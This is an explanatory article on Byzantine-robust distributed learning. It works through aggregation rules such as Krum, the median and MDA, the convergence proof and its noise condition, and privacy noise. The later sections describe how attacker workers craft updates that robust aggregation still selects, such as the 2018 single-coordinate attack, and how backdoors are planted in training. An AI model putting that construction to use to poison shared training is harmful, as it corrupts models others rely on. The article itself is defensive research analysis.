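# Hidden Vulnerabilities of Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning

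## Distributed training, Byzantine workers and robust averaging

Byzantine-robust distributed learning studies how to train one model on many computers when some of them may return false results. Each computer, or worker, processes its own share of the data, and a central server combines what the workers send into a single model. A Byzantine worker may send anything, either because its hardware has failed or an attacker controls it. The other workers are called honest.

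Since 2017 researchers have proposed merging rules with proofs that training still converges if few enough workers are Byzantine. Convergence means that the model settles where further steps bring almost no improvement. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that convergence is not enough for models with very many parameters, because these rules still leave an attacker leeway to do damage.

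### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, called parameters, and in a large neural network d can be many billions. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce a measure of error. Each step uses the gradient, a list of d numbers that give how fast the error rises as each parameter increases. A small step in the direction opposite to the gradient therefore lowers the error.

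Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the standard synchronous round. The server sends the current parameters to all n workers. Each honest worker draws a sample of data, computes an estimate of the gradient from it and sends that estimate back. The server then applies an aggregation rule F, which turns the n vectors into one, and updates the model:

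new parameters = old parameters − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here V₁ to Vₙ are the vectors the server receives and γ is the step size. If a worker sends nothing, the server uses a vector of zeros instead. In this model, the server is trustworthy and only workers can misbehave.

In federated learning, the workers are phones or other devices that do not share their data. Malinovskii (2026) explains in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* that sending a large update over a mobile network can take far more time and energy than computing it. Each device therefore often takes several training steps alone and returns its updated parameters instead of one gradient. This changes little for the aggregation rule, which still has to combine n vectors of length d into one.

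F is usually the plain average, because averaging reduces noise. Each honest estimate equals the true gradient plus noise from the random sample of data. If the noise in one coordinate has standard deviation σ, the noise in the average of n independent estimates has standard deviation σ/√n. Other choices of F lose some of this noise reduction.

### Why one false value is enough

Suppose three honest workers send 2, 3 and 4 for some parameter, so their average is 3. A fourth, Byzantine worker can make the average −100 by sending −409, which brings the sum to −400. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that if the aggregation rule is a weighted sum with no weight equal to zero, one Byzantine worker that knows the other vectors can make the output any vector.

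The median, the middle value in sorted order, behaves quite differently. With an even number of values it is the midpoint of the middle two, so the list −409, 2, 3, 4 has median 2.5. Had the fourth worker sent plus one million, the median would be 3.5. Those are the two extremes. The attacker can push the result around inside the range of the honest values but cannot get it out of there, as long as honest workers form a majority. (The small push from 3 to 2.5 looks harmless. Much of the later literature on attacks is about pushes of that size, repeated across millions of parameters.)

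In federated learning, the server cannot check the workers' calculations because it never sees the data. In a data centre, it could have several machines repeat every calculation, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work. No aggregation rule can cope in general once half the workers are Byzantine, because those workers could compute correct gradients on a different data set and the server would have no reason to prefer either half.

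Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, trace the term "Byzantine" to a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, "The Byzantine Generals Problem", in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. In distributed computing, the term came to mean the most general kind of fault. A survey by Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, lists it alongside crashes, missing replies and replies at the wrong time. Feng and colleagues applied a median to distributed learning in 2014, and Su and Vaidya published fault-tolerant optimization methods in 2016. Krum and a method based on the geometric median followed in 2017, and Yin and colleagues analyzed the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean in 2018.

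### The basic rules, worked on five points

Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters. Workers A to D are honest and send (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), whose average is (1.5, 1.75). Worker E is Byzantine and sends (9, 8), which moves the average of all five to (3, 3).

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. In the example, the sorted first coordinates are 1, 1, 2, 2, 9 and the sorted second coordinates are 1, 1, 2, 3, 8, so the output is (2, 2). The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. With one value dropped at each end, the example gives about (1.67, 2). Both rules process each of the d coordinates independently, so the result may be a vector that no worker sent.

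The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the vectors received. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, note that squaring the distances in this definition gives the plain average, so the robustness comes entirely from not squaring them. Squaring makes a vector pull harder on the result the further away it lies, while with unsquared distances every vector pulls equally hard. In the example, the geometric median is (2, 2), and it would stay there if E sent (900, 800).

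Chen and colleagues also give a bound for the geometric median. If three quarters of the vectors lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within 3r of that point. If only 60 per cent do, the bound is 6r, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half. Their method sorts the workers into groups, averages within each group, and takes the geometric median of the group averages. Using a single group gives the plain average, and using one worker per group gives the geometric median of all the workers' vectors.

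Krum selects one of the vectors received. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat the obvious way of doing this, which is to take the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Suppose four honest workers send 1, 2, 2 and 3, one attacker sends 102, and the other sends 22. The first attacker's number won't be selected, but it raises the average of all six numbers to 22, which is what its partner sent. Since the average always minimizes the sum of squared distances, the server picks 22.

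Krum ignores distant vectors when scoring. Each vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n−f−2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of Byzantine workers the server has to tolerate. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score. A vector does not count as its own neighbour, as *Fall of Empires* (2019) makes explicit. Krum requires n to be at least 2f+3, which ensures that every score includes at least one honest neighbour, so a Byzantine vector cannot get a low score only by being close to other Byzantine vectors.

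In the example n is 5 and f is 1, which just meets the requirement and leaves two neighbours per score.

| Worker | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 (to B), 2 (to D) | 3 |
| B | (2, 1) | 1 (to A), 1 (to D) | 2 |
| C | (1, 3) | 2 (to D), 4 (to A) | 6 |
| D | (2, 2) | 1 (to B), 2 (to A or C) | 3 |
| E | (9, 8) | 85 (to D), 89 (to C) | 174 |

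B has the lowest score, so Krum outputs (2, 1). E's vector is too far from the others to be selected. Now suppose E knows what the others are sending and chooses (2.5, 1.5) instead. Its squared distances to B and D are 0.5 each, giving it a score of 1, while B and D now score 1.5 each. Krum outputs the Byzantine vector, whose first coordinate is larger than any honest worker's. Krum is therefore not guaranteed to pick an honest update. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues is built on this case and limits how far a selected Byzantine vector can lie from the true gradient.

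Krum's designers named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. Its running time grows with the square of the number of workers, which they consider acceptable compared with searching every group of n−f vectors for the most compact one. Krum outputs a single worker's estimate, so it loses the noise reduction that made averaging attractive. A variant that averages several selected vectors recovers part of that reduction.

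Aggregation rules such as the coordinate-wise median and Krum can give wrong results even with no attacker present. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which honest workers send +1 or −1 at random. The true mean is 0, but with an odd number of workers both rules must return +1 or −1. This error has no fixed direction. Skewed noise is worse because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean (1.26 against 1.5 in one of the paper's cases), and adding more workers does not remove this difference.

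### What the attacker knows and wants

Proofs of robustness usually assume a very strong opponent, and a guarantee that holds against it also holds against every weaker one. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, the Byzantine workers are omniscient: they know the aggregation rule, see every honest vector before choosing their own, and can coordinate. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker know all the training data and the server's random choices, and let it take over a different set of workers in each round. The server therefore gains nothing by averaging a random subset of the updates, since the attacker knows in advance which subset it will be.

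A more limited attacker sees only the data on the workers it controls, which is closer to the position of someone who has taken over a few hundred phones. If all workers hold similar data, this attacker can still estimate the average and spread of the honest updates by computing honest gradients on its own machines.

Collusion matters separately from what the attackers know. Besides using the sacrifice trick above, colluding workers can all send the same vector. The distance between identical vectors is zero, which lowers all these workers' Krum scores. Workers that fail independently, for instance through faulty memory, would hardly ever produce this pattern.

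Attackers also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop it from learning. A backdoor attack makes the model commit one chosen mistake, such as reading any road sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit, and leaves its other behavior intact. An operator who tests the finished model on ordinary data would probably notice a successful untargeted attack but could easily miss a backdoor. Either attacker can send invented vectors or, as Bouhata and colleagues describe, put false labels or inputs into the training data so that the resulting gradients point the wrong way. Yin and colleagues warn that even moderate false values, which are hard to detect, can significantly reduce performance.

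### Distance in high dimension

In the two-parameter example a dangerous vector was also a visibly distant one. That connection weakens as d grows.

If the noise in two honest workers' updates is independent and has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the difference between the updates has variance 2σ² in each coordinate. Adding up d coordinates gives an expected squared distance of 2dσ², the figure Blanchard and colleagues use in their proof, so the typical distance is √(2d)·σ. For a model with a million parameters, small by current standards, that is about 1,414σ. Each update is also about √d·σ, or 1,000σ, from the true gradient. If the noise follows a bell curve, the distances between pairs of honest workers vary by only about σ around 1,414σ, so an honest worker's nearest honest neighbour is barely closer than the others.

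An omniscient attacker can estimate the true gradient well by averaging the honest updates, and can start from there. That point is only 1,000σ from each honest worker, closer than the honest workers are to one another. The attacker can add an error of length 1,000σ before its vector is as far from the honest workers as they typically are from one another, because the squared distances add (1,000² + 1,000² ≈ 1,414²). It can distribute this error in very different ways.

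A Byzantine worker could put all of its deviation into one parameter. That value would then be 1,000 standard deviations from the true one, while honest values are almost never more than four or five away. A coordinate-wise median would discard it, but a rule that measures only total distance could not tell the vector from an honest one.

The attacker could instead shift every parameter by σ. No single coordinate would look unusual, because about one in six honest values lies further out on the same side, but the combined shift would still have a length of 1,000σ. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes this weakness of coordinate-wise rules, noting that a vector can be small in every coordinate and still large as a whole. Measuring total distance wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the honest noise is just as long.

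With two parameters these options barely differ, as the allowance is 1.41σ in one coordinate or σ in each of two. The ratio between them is √d, so the difference grows with the number of parameters. Real gradients do not have equal, independent noise in all coordinates, so these figures are exact only in an idealized case, but the growth with d does not require perfectly even noise. The bound for the geometric median also grows with d. Its factor of 3 or 6 does not depend on d, but it multiplies a radius r that has to contain the honest updates, and r grows like √d·σ.

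Whether an error of length √d·σ ruins training depends on the length of the true gradient. If the gradient is much longer than the error, the attacker can only tilt the step a little, but if it is shorter, the attacker may be able to reverse the step. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum assumes the first case. Bulyan, a later rule by El Mhamdi and colleagues, selects vectors with a rule such as Krum and then checks each coordinate to limit the error concentrated in one parameter.

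## The convergence proof for Krum and whether training meets its conditions

Blanchard and colleagues prove that training with Krum converges if the true gradient is always much longer than the noise in one worker's update. How much longer depends on n and f. With n = 51 workers, f = 12 of them Byzantine, the gradient has to be more than 23 times as long as the noise. The proof first shows that Krum's output in a single round points roughly the right way on average, and then that any rule with this property drives the gradient to zero over many rounds.

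### The property a rule needs

The proof assumes that the vectors from honest workers are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is g, the true gradient at the current parameters. In practice, this requires all honest workers to sample from the same pool of data and their estimates to have no systematic error. Training on phones that each hold a different person's messages would break this assumption.

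An aggregation rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if it meets two requirements wherever the Byzantine workers stand in the list:

(i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, the average of ‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of an honest vector's length, where the orders of the moments in each product add up to r.

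E is the average over the random draws of data. The angle brackets denote the scalar product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart, so requirement (i) means the average step goes downhill. If the average output lies within a distance R of g, and R is less than the length of g, then (i) holds with the angle α given by sin α = R/‖g‖. For example, if R is half the length of g, α is 30 degrees and the average step keeps at least half of the true gradient's downhill movement.

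Only the average output has to point the right way. The output in any one round may point uphill, and the proof relies on many small steps to even this out. A rule can also have an acceptable average but output an enormous vector once in a thousand rounds. Requirement (ii) excludes this by limiting the size of the output relative to the size of honest vectors.

### How the proof limits a Byzantine vector that Krum selects

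To establish (i), Blanchard and colleagues must bound the distance between Krum's average output and g. They compare the vector Krum selects with the average of its honest neighbours. Krum scores each vector using n−f−2 neighbours. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least n−2f−2 are honest.

If the selected vector is honest, the comparison is easy. The expected squared distance between two honest vectors is 2dσ², and the squared distance from a vector to the average of several vectors is at most the average of its squared distances to them.

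The hard case is when Krum selects a Byzantine vector, because the attacker may have designed it after seeing all the others. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score, so the Byzantine vector's score is at most that of any honest worker i. Part of worker i's score comes from its distances to honest neighbours, which the attacker cannot influence. The rest comes from its distances to Byzantine neighbours, which a counting argument bounds. Of the n−1 other vectors, n−f−2 are worker i's neighbours, which leaves f+1. Only f workers are Byzantine, so at least one of the remaining vectors is honest, and it is at least as far from worker i as every neighbour is. Each Byzantine neighbour therefore adds no more to worker i's score than this honest vector would have.

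The distances between honest workers' vectors thus limit the score of a selected Byzantine vector, which limits its distance from its honest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the way honest values bound a one-dimensional median. The same reasoning limits the length of a selected Byzantine vector, which gives requirement (ii).

Adding up the cases gives a distance of at most η(n, f)·√d·σ between Krum's average output and g, where

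η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [ f·(n−f−2) + f²·(n−f−1) ] / (n−2f−2) ) )

If this distance is less than the gradient's norm (η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖), then Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient with sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ/‖g‖. Krum's requirement that n be at least 2f+3 keeps the denominator in η positive.

One step of the published proof is not fully justified. It assumes that the average of the selected vector's honest neighbours has mean g because every honest vector does. But which vectors count as neighbours depends on the values the workers sent, and with skewed noise the vectors around the selected one are not a representative sample. Correcting for this adds an error of at most √((n−f)/(n−2f−2))·√d·σ, which for 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, raises the factor in front of √d·σ only from 23.5 to 24.7.

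The proof also requires that all false values come from at most f workers. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), which restates the result for Krum, considers a setting where the false values may come from different workers in different coordinates. Krum is not resilient in that setting, because with enough coordinates every worker may send at least one false value.

### The factor for 51 workers

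With n = 51 and f = 12, n−f is 39 and n−2f−2 is 25. The fraction in the formula is (12·37 + 144·38)/25, or 236.64. Adding 39 and doubling gives 551.28, whose square root is 23.48. The total noise in one worker's update, √d·σ, must therefore stay below 1/23.48, or about 4.3 per cent, of the gradient's length. Just under that limit, α is close to 90 degrees and the proof guarantees almost no progress. To keep α below 30 degrees, the noise must stay below 2.1 per cent.

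A worker can lower its noise by averaging over more examples. Blanchard and colleagues note that a batch of b examples divides σ by √b. To meet the condition, b must therefore exceed η² times the squared noise-to-gradient ratio for a single example. If one example's noise is the same length as the gradient, 552 examples per worker are enough. If it is ten times as long, each worker needs about 55,000, and the 39 honest workers together process more than two million examples for one step.

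The number of Byzantine workers that the server wants to tolerate makes a large difference:

| Byzantine workers out of 51 | η | Noise allowed, as a share of the gradient | Batch per worker if one example's noise is ten times the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 9.8% | 10,400 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 7.9% | 16,100 |
| 12 | 23.5 | 4.3% | 55,100 |
| 20 | 53.5 | 1.9% | 286,000 |
| 24 | 176.7 | 0.57% | 3.1 million |

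Krum allows up to 24 Byzantine workers here, but at that number the noise condition is nearly useless. The common claim that Krum works when just under half the workers are Byzantine is true only with this qualification.

Much of η comes from overcounting in the proof and need not reflect what an attacker can achieve. The proof has to bound the distance to one far-off honest worker. Blanchard and colleagues cannot know in advance which worker that will be, so they add up the distances to all 38 candidates, which accounts for about four fifths of the 551. They leave open whether a smaller factor would do, and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) later proved a much tighter bound for a slightly adapted Krum. Averaging several selected vectors doesn't make the 2017 condition easier to meet, because the proof for that variant uses the same η and doesn't account for the noise that averaging removes.

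Other rules have conditions of the same form with different limits. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) lists several. For 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, its formulas allow noise of up to 16 per cent of the gradient for the coordinate-wise median, 85 per cent for the trimmed mean and 115 per cent for MDA, a rule that averages the most compact group of n−f vectors. MDA tolerates the most noise, but it has to search through all such groups, and their number grows very quickly as n and f increase.

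### From one good round to convergence

The convergence theorem needs further assumptions about the cost function Q, the measure of error that training reduces:

- Q is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
- The step sizes shrink, but not too fast. Their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- Honest estimates are unbiased, and their second, third and fourth moments grow no faster than the matching power of the parameters' length.
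- Far from the origin, the gradient does not vanish and points roughly outward, so that a step against it brings the parameters back.
- The noise condition holds at every point x with one fixed angle α below 90 degrees: η·√d·σ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖·sin α, where ∇Q(x) is the true gradient at x.

Under these assumptions, the gradient converges to zero with probability one. The proof first shows that the parameters stay in a bounded region. Within that region, each round lowers the loss on average by an amount proportional to the step size times the squared length of the gradient, apart from an error proportional to the squared step size. The errors have a finite sum because the squared step sizes do. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the decreases also have a finite sum. But the step sizes themselves sum to infinity, so the gradient must keep returning to values near zero. The proof then shows that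 the gradient's length converges, so its limit must be zero.

If the cost function is convex, roughly shaped like a single bowl, the gradient is zero only where the cost is lowest. Neural networks have non-convex cost functions, and there the gradient is also zero at poor local minima and at saddle points, where the cost falls in some directions and rises in others. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that in such problems one generally cannot prove that training reaches a local minimum, even on a single machine with no attacker.

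Still, the limitation matters more when an attacker is present. Ordinary noise doesn't steer training toward a particular flat point, but an attacker may, and the theorem doesn't limit the attacker's influence over where training ends up. The theorem also covers only the cost function on honest data. A backdoor that ordinary examples never trigger barely affects this function, so a vanishing gradient is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

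### The condition near a solution

At any point where the gradient is zero, the noise condition can hold only if the noise is also zero. This happens when every training example has zero gradient on its own, for instance because the model fits them all perfectly. In other problems, the noise stays at some positive level while the gradient shrinks, so each halving of the gradient quadruples the batch size needed, and no finite batch is large enough at the solution. In these problems the assumption, taken literally, conflicts with the theorem's conclusion. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, list vanishing uncertainty among the non-standard assumptions of earlier work on robust training.

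Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and interpret their theorem more weakly. When the gradient is shorter than η·√d·σ, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias Krum's choice. On this reading, training reaches a region where the gradient is at most that long, and they describe the cost function there as "almost flat".

How flat this is depends on η. A simple example gives an idea of the size: a model that only has to learn the mean of its data, where the cost is half the average squared distance between the parameters and the examples. The gradient is then the difference between the parameters and the true mean, so its length is the distance between them. The noise in one example's gradient has length √d·σ wherever the parameters are. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, and batches of 100, the condition fails once the parameters are within 2.35·√d·σ of the true mean.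 At that distance, the cost is still 6.5 times its minimum. For the condition to hold until the cost is within 1 per cent of its minimum, each worker would need batches of about 55,000. The number of parameters cancels out of both the cost ratio and the required batch size, so these results hold for a model of any size.

The region may even contain the starting point. If the noise is more than 4.3 per cent of the gradient when training begins, the starting point already counts as almost flat, and the theorem gives no reason to expect any progress.

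The condition compares √d·σ with the length of the gradient, which also depends on the number of parameters d. If a larger model's gradient entries are as large and as noisy on average as a smaller model's, both quantities grow in proportion to √d and their ratio stays the same. A large d makes the condition harder to meet when the gradient's length grows more slowly than √d·σ, for example because only a few parameters have large gradient entries while all of them are noisy.

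### Evidence from attacked training runs

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) identifies the main weakness of the defences of the time as their need for a low noise-to-gradient ratio. It proposes worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients. This increases the noise in what the server receives but increases the length of the underlying gradient more, so the ratio falls.

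They tested momentum in 736 training configurations with two attacks and six defences, running each configuration five times for a total of 3,680 runs. Where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20 per cent, momentum always recovered some accuracy, and in more than 60 per cent of these cases it recovered at least 20 per cent.

Lowering the ratio helped so regularly that the ratio is probably not just an artefact of the proofs. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the ratio, because momentum also changes how errors from different rounds combine. In the remaining cases, somewhat under 40 per cent, the recovery was smaller, so a lower ratio did not always undo most of the damage. The results measure accuracy, which is what an operator cares about, but not the share of rounds in which a given rule's condition held.

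### Why privacy noise makes the condition harder to meet

In federated learning, a server that aggregates gradients correctly could still use them to learn about a user's examples. The usual protection is differential privacy, which requires that replacing one example in a batch hardly changes the probability of any output. Each worker achieves this by adding random noise to its gradient before sending it.

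Guerraoui and colleagues studied what this does to Byzantine resilience. In their setting, workers shorten any gradient that is longer than some limit C. They then add independent noise to every coordinate, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation

s = 2C · √(2·ln(1.25/δ)) / (b·p)

Here b is the batch size, and p, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the privacy in each round, with smaller values giving more privacy. The very small number δ is roughly the probability that the protection fails.

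The formula for s does not contain d. Replacing one example can change the batch average by a vector of length at most 2C/b. That change could lie in any direction, so every coordinate needs enough noise to hide all of it. The total privacy noise is therefore √d·s, which grows with the model. With ordinary sampling noise, the gradient may also grow as parameters are added, but here it can't grow with the noise because the workers cap its length at C.

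Adding the variance of the privacy noise to that of the sampling noise gives the new condition:

√( d·σ² + d·s² ) / ‖g‖ ≤ k

where k is the limit for the rule in question, which is 1/η for Krum. Privacy noise falls in proportion to b, faster than sampling noise, which falls only with √b. Even so, b has to grow at least like √d to keep up. For Krum, Bulyan and the coordinate-wise median, Guerraoui and colleagues show that b must be at least of the order √(n·d). For MDA, the alternative to larger batches is to tolerate a Byzantine fraction that shrinks like 1/√d.

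Their example is ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 25.6 million parameters. The square root of that number is about 5,060, so they estimate that each worker needs a batch of more than 5,000 examples, which they consider clearly impractical. That estimate leaves out the constants, and the requirement is much larger with them. With δ at one in a million, the weakest privacy (p close to 1), and 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the formulas require about 47,000 examples per worker for MDA and about 1.26 million for Krum. Both numbers assume a gradient of maximum length and no sampling noise.

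Guerraoui and colleagues also derive a convergence rate for strongly convex costs, whose curvature is everywhere at least some positive constant. After T rounds, the remaining error under any (α, f)-Byzantine resilient rule is at most of the order d·ln(1/δ)/(T·b²·p²). Without privacy noise, it is of the order 1/T and does not depend on d.

The problem of learning a mean shows that the dependence on d is real. Even if an imaginary rule always output an honest worker's vector, which no real rule could do, the error would still grow in proportion to d. No Byzantine worker affects the result in this example, so better filtering would not remove the growth. Averaging over n honest workers would reduce the variance by a factor of n, which is little help if d is in the millions.

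### A small test of the privacy condition

Guerraoui and colleagues then trained a model small enough that training could meet the condition. It had 69 parameters and learned to recognize phishing websites from 68 features, using 8,400 examples for training and 2,655 for testing. There were 11 workers, five of them Byzantine, and the server used MDA. (Krum would need at least 13 workers to tolerate five.) The Byzantine workers carried out one of two published attacks, and the researchers ran each setting five times with δ set to one in a million.

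For this set-up, MDA's limit k is 0.42. Under the noise formula, the privacy part of the ratio is smallest when p is close to 1 and the gradient has its maximum length. Stronger privacy or a shorter gradient would raise it.

| Batch size | Privacy noise, at least, as a share of the gradient (limit 42%) | With privacy noise, no attack | With privacy noise and an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 176% | Almost unaffected | Protection clearly weaker |
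| 500 | 18% | Unaffected | Unaffected |

With batches of 50 and no privacy noise, the model reached the minimum loss within 100 steps whether or not there was an attack. At this batch size, the attack and the privacy noise did damage only when combined. With batches of 10, the privacy noise alone held training back considerably.

The pattern fits the condition, which certainly fails at a batch size of 50 and may hold at 500. The comparison is rough because the runs used momentum, which averages over many steps and which the formula does not include. Guerraoui and colleagues do not call the conflict a strict impossibility. Batches of 500 resolve it for this model, which has only 69 parameters, but they are 50 times as large as the smallest batches that suffice without attack or privacy noise.

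### When the condition fails

The condition discussed so far is sufficient for training to converge, provided the theorem's other assumptions also hold. If the condition fails, the proof doesn't establish whether training converges. Guerraoui and colleagues point out that researchers had no necessary conditions to work with, so checking the noise-to-gradient ratio was the only theoretical test for this kind of resilience.

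Krum can work even when the condition fails. Suppose the server runs Krum with f set to 12, but all 51 workers are honest and their noise is symmetric, so that every error is as likely as its opposite. Reflecting all the vectors through g leaves the distances between them unchanged, so Krum selects the same worker and outputs the reflection of that worker's original vector. The average output is therefore exactly g, even if the noise is a hundred times as long as the gradient. Training would be slow, but it would go in the right direction.

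In the phishing experiment, which included real attacks, the model trained with batches of 500 reached the minimum loss despite both the attack and the privacy noise. As it approached that minimum, the true gradient shrank towards zero while the privacy noise stayed constant, so the condition must have failed at some point along the way. Across the wider set of runs, slightly more privacy noise led to slightly worse results, with no sudden collapse. The proof stops applying beyond its limit, but performance need not change abruptly there.

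A violated condition is still a concern, because the theorem covers every possible attack, while the cases above had either no Byzantine workers or one of two fixed attacks. An operator whose noise exceeds the limit no longer has the theorem's guarantee and cannot tell from the ratio how much protection remains. Showing that Krum fails under such noise requires constructing Byzantine vectors that Krum selects and that keep the model from learning.

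## The 2018 attack on a single coordinate and the Bulyan defence

El Mhamdi and colleagues constructed such vectors in 2018. Their main attack puts all of its error into a single parameter. It exploits the fact that the convergence theorem guarantees a vanishing gradient but not a good model.

This gap seldom matters when nobody interferes with training. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks have many local minima of similar quality, so a network that converges usually works reasonably well. But an attacker who adds the same kind of error in every round can push the parameters into a region that ordinary training rarely reaches, and training may then converge there.

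### Building the attack

In each round the attacker waits for the honest vectors, averages them and adds a number γ to one coordinate:

B = (average of the honest vectors) + γ · E

E is 1 in the attacked coordinate and 0 everywhere else. All f Byzantine workers send B, and the attacker makes γ as large as it can while the server's rule still selects B.

The distances between vectors limit γ. If every coordinate has equal, independent noise, the squared distance from B to each honest vector is about dσ² + γ², while the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2dσ². B is therefore closer to an honest vector than another honest vector is, as long as γ is less than √d·σ. For a model with a million parameters, this limit is the 1,000σ already calculated.

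The same limit applies to Brute, which El Mhamdi and colleagues use as a benchmark and later papers call MDA. Brute averages the group of n−f vectors whose two most distant members are closest together. If n is 2f+1 and γ is below √d·σ, the f copies of B and one honest vector form a tighter group than the honest vectors do, so Brute averages that group. Brute is also impractical because it searches through all groups. For 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, there are 1.4·10¹⁶ groups, and a server that checked a billion per second would need more than five months for one round.

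Krum leaves more room because the Byzantine vectors are identical. Suppose n has the smallest value Krum allows, 2f+3, so that each score covers f+1 neighbours. B has f−1 copies of itself at distance zero, so only two honest vectors add to its score, which is 2(dσ² + γ²). Once γ exceeds √d·σ, the nearest neighbours of an honest vector are all honest, and its score is about 2(f+1)·dσ². Krum then selects B if

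2(dσ² + γ²) < 2(f+1)·dσ², which means γ < √f · √d · σ

With 18 Byzantine workers among 39 and a million parameters, γ can be about 4,200σ.

The third rule in the study, GeoMed, outputs the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. It substitutes for the geometric median, which takes more computation and may not be one of the received vectors. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the largest γ for GeoMed grows with f rather than √f. For the same 39 workers, this maximum is about 9,400σ.

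El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the attacker does not need to see the honest vectors, since it can estimate their average from its own data. Finding the best γ also takes little computation. The 2018 attack searches over one number, and the squared distance from B to an honest vector is a simple quadratic in γ. Once the attacker has computed the distances between the honest vectors, as the server does for Krum in every round, it can test another γ with almost no extra computation. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues argue otherwise in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019). They estimate about 10²⁰ operations per round for 100 workers and a billion parameters, and conclude that a rule like Krum may be enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. Their estimate is for a regression in d dimensions with a precision of 10⁻⁹, rather than a search over one number.

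A server could try to catch a single large value by measuring distance with the infinity norm, which takes only the largest difference in any coordinate. For two honest vectors with a million parameters and bell-curve noise, that difference is about 7σ, so a spike of 1,000σ would stand out. But smaller differences don't affect this norm, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace E with a vector of ones and add γ to every coordinate. Under Brute, the attacker can then add about 2σ to each coordinate, for a total error of about 2,000σ.

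### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on two image-recognition tasks. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a network with about 80,000 parameters and stopped the attack after 50 rounds ("epochs" in the paper). For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, they used a network with a million parameters and never stopped the attack. They trained both networks for 1,000 rounds and measured distances with the Euclidean norm. The estimates of γ below come from the calculation above and assume equal, independent noise.

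| Task | Rule | Honest + Byzantine workers | Largest γ, as a multiple of √d·σ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 30 + 27 | 5.2 | No recovery in the 950 rounds after the attack |
| MNIST | GeoMed | 30 + 27 | 13.6 | No recovery in the 950 rounds after the attack |
| MNIST | Brute | 6 + 5 | 1.0 | Escaped the trap |
| CIFAR-10 | Krum | 21 + 18 | 4.2 | Accuracy down 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | GeoMed | 21 + 18 | 9.4 | No useful model |
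| CIFAR-10 | Brute | 6 + 5 | 1.0 | Accuracy preserved |

The damage on CIFAR-10 increases with γ. However, the comparison favors Brute because its workers used batches of 256 images, while those for the other rules used 83 or 128. Larger batches reduce σ, which reduces the attacker's allowance. Brute's success also depended on the experimental settings. When El Mhamdi and colleagues raised the initial learning rate (the step size) on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.5, all three rules produced ineffective models. The same happened on MNIST when the rules measured distances with the infinity norm and faced the matching attack, even though that attack also stopped after 50 rounds.

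A higher learning rate makes each step in the wrong direction longer. In a separate MNIST test with only 9 Byzantine workers and 30 honest ones, Krum and GeoMed still failed at an initial rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack, but learning was needlessly slow. An operator can therefore gain some protection by using smaller steps or larger batches, but training then takes more time or computation.

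The MNIST runs are the better evidence that an attacker can trap training in a bad region, because the model did not recover even though the attack stopped 950 rounds before the end. But they do not show that the convergence theorem applied. With 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, the factor η in Krum's noise condition is 209, so the noise must stay below 0.48 per cent of the gradient's length. For batches of 83, the noise in a single image's gradient would have to be below about 4.4 per cent of that length, which is very unlikely. El Mhamdi and colleagues report neither the noise-to-gradient ratio nor the length of the gradient at the end. The runs may have converged to a useless flat point, as the paper's argument describes, or they may not have met the theorem's conditions at all.

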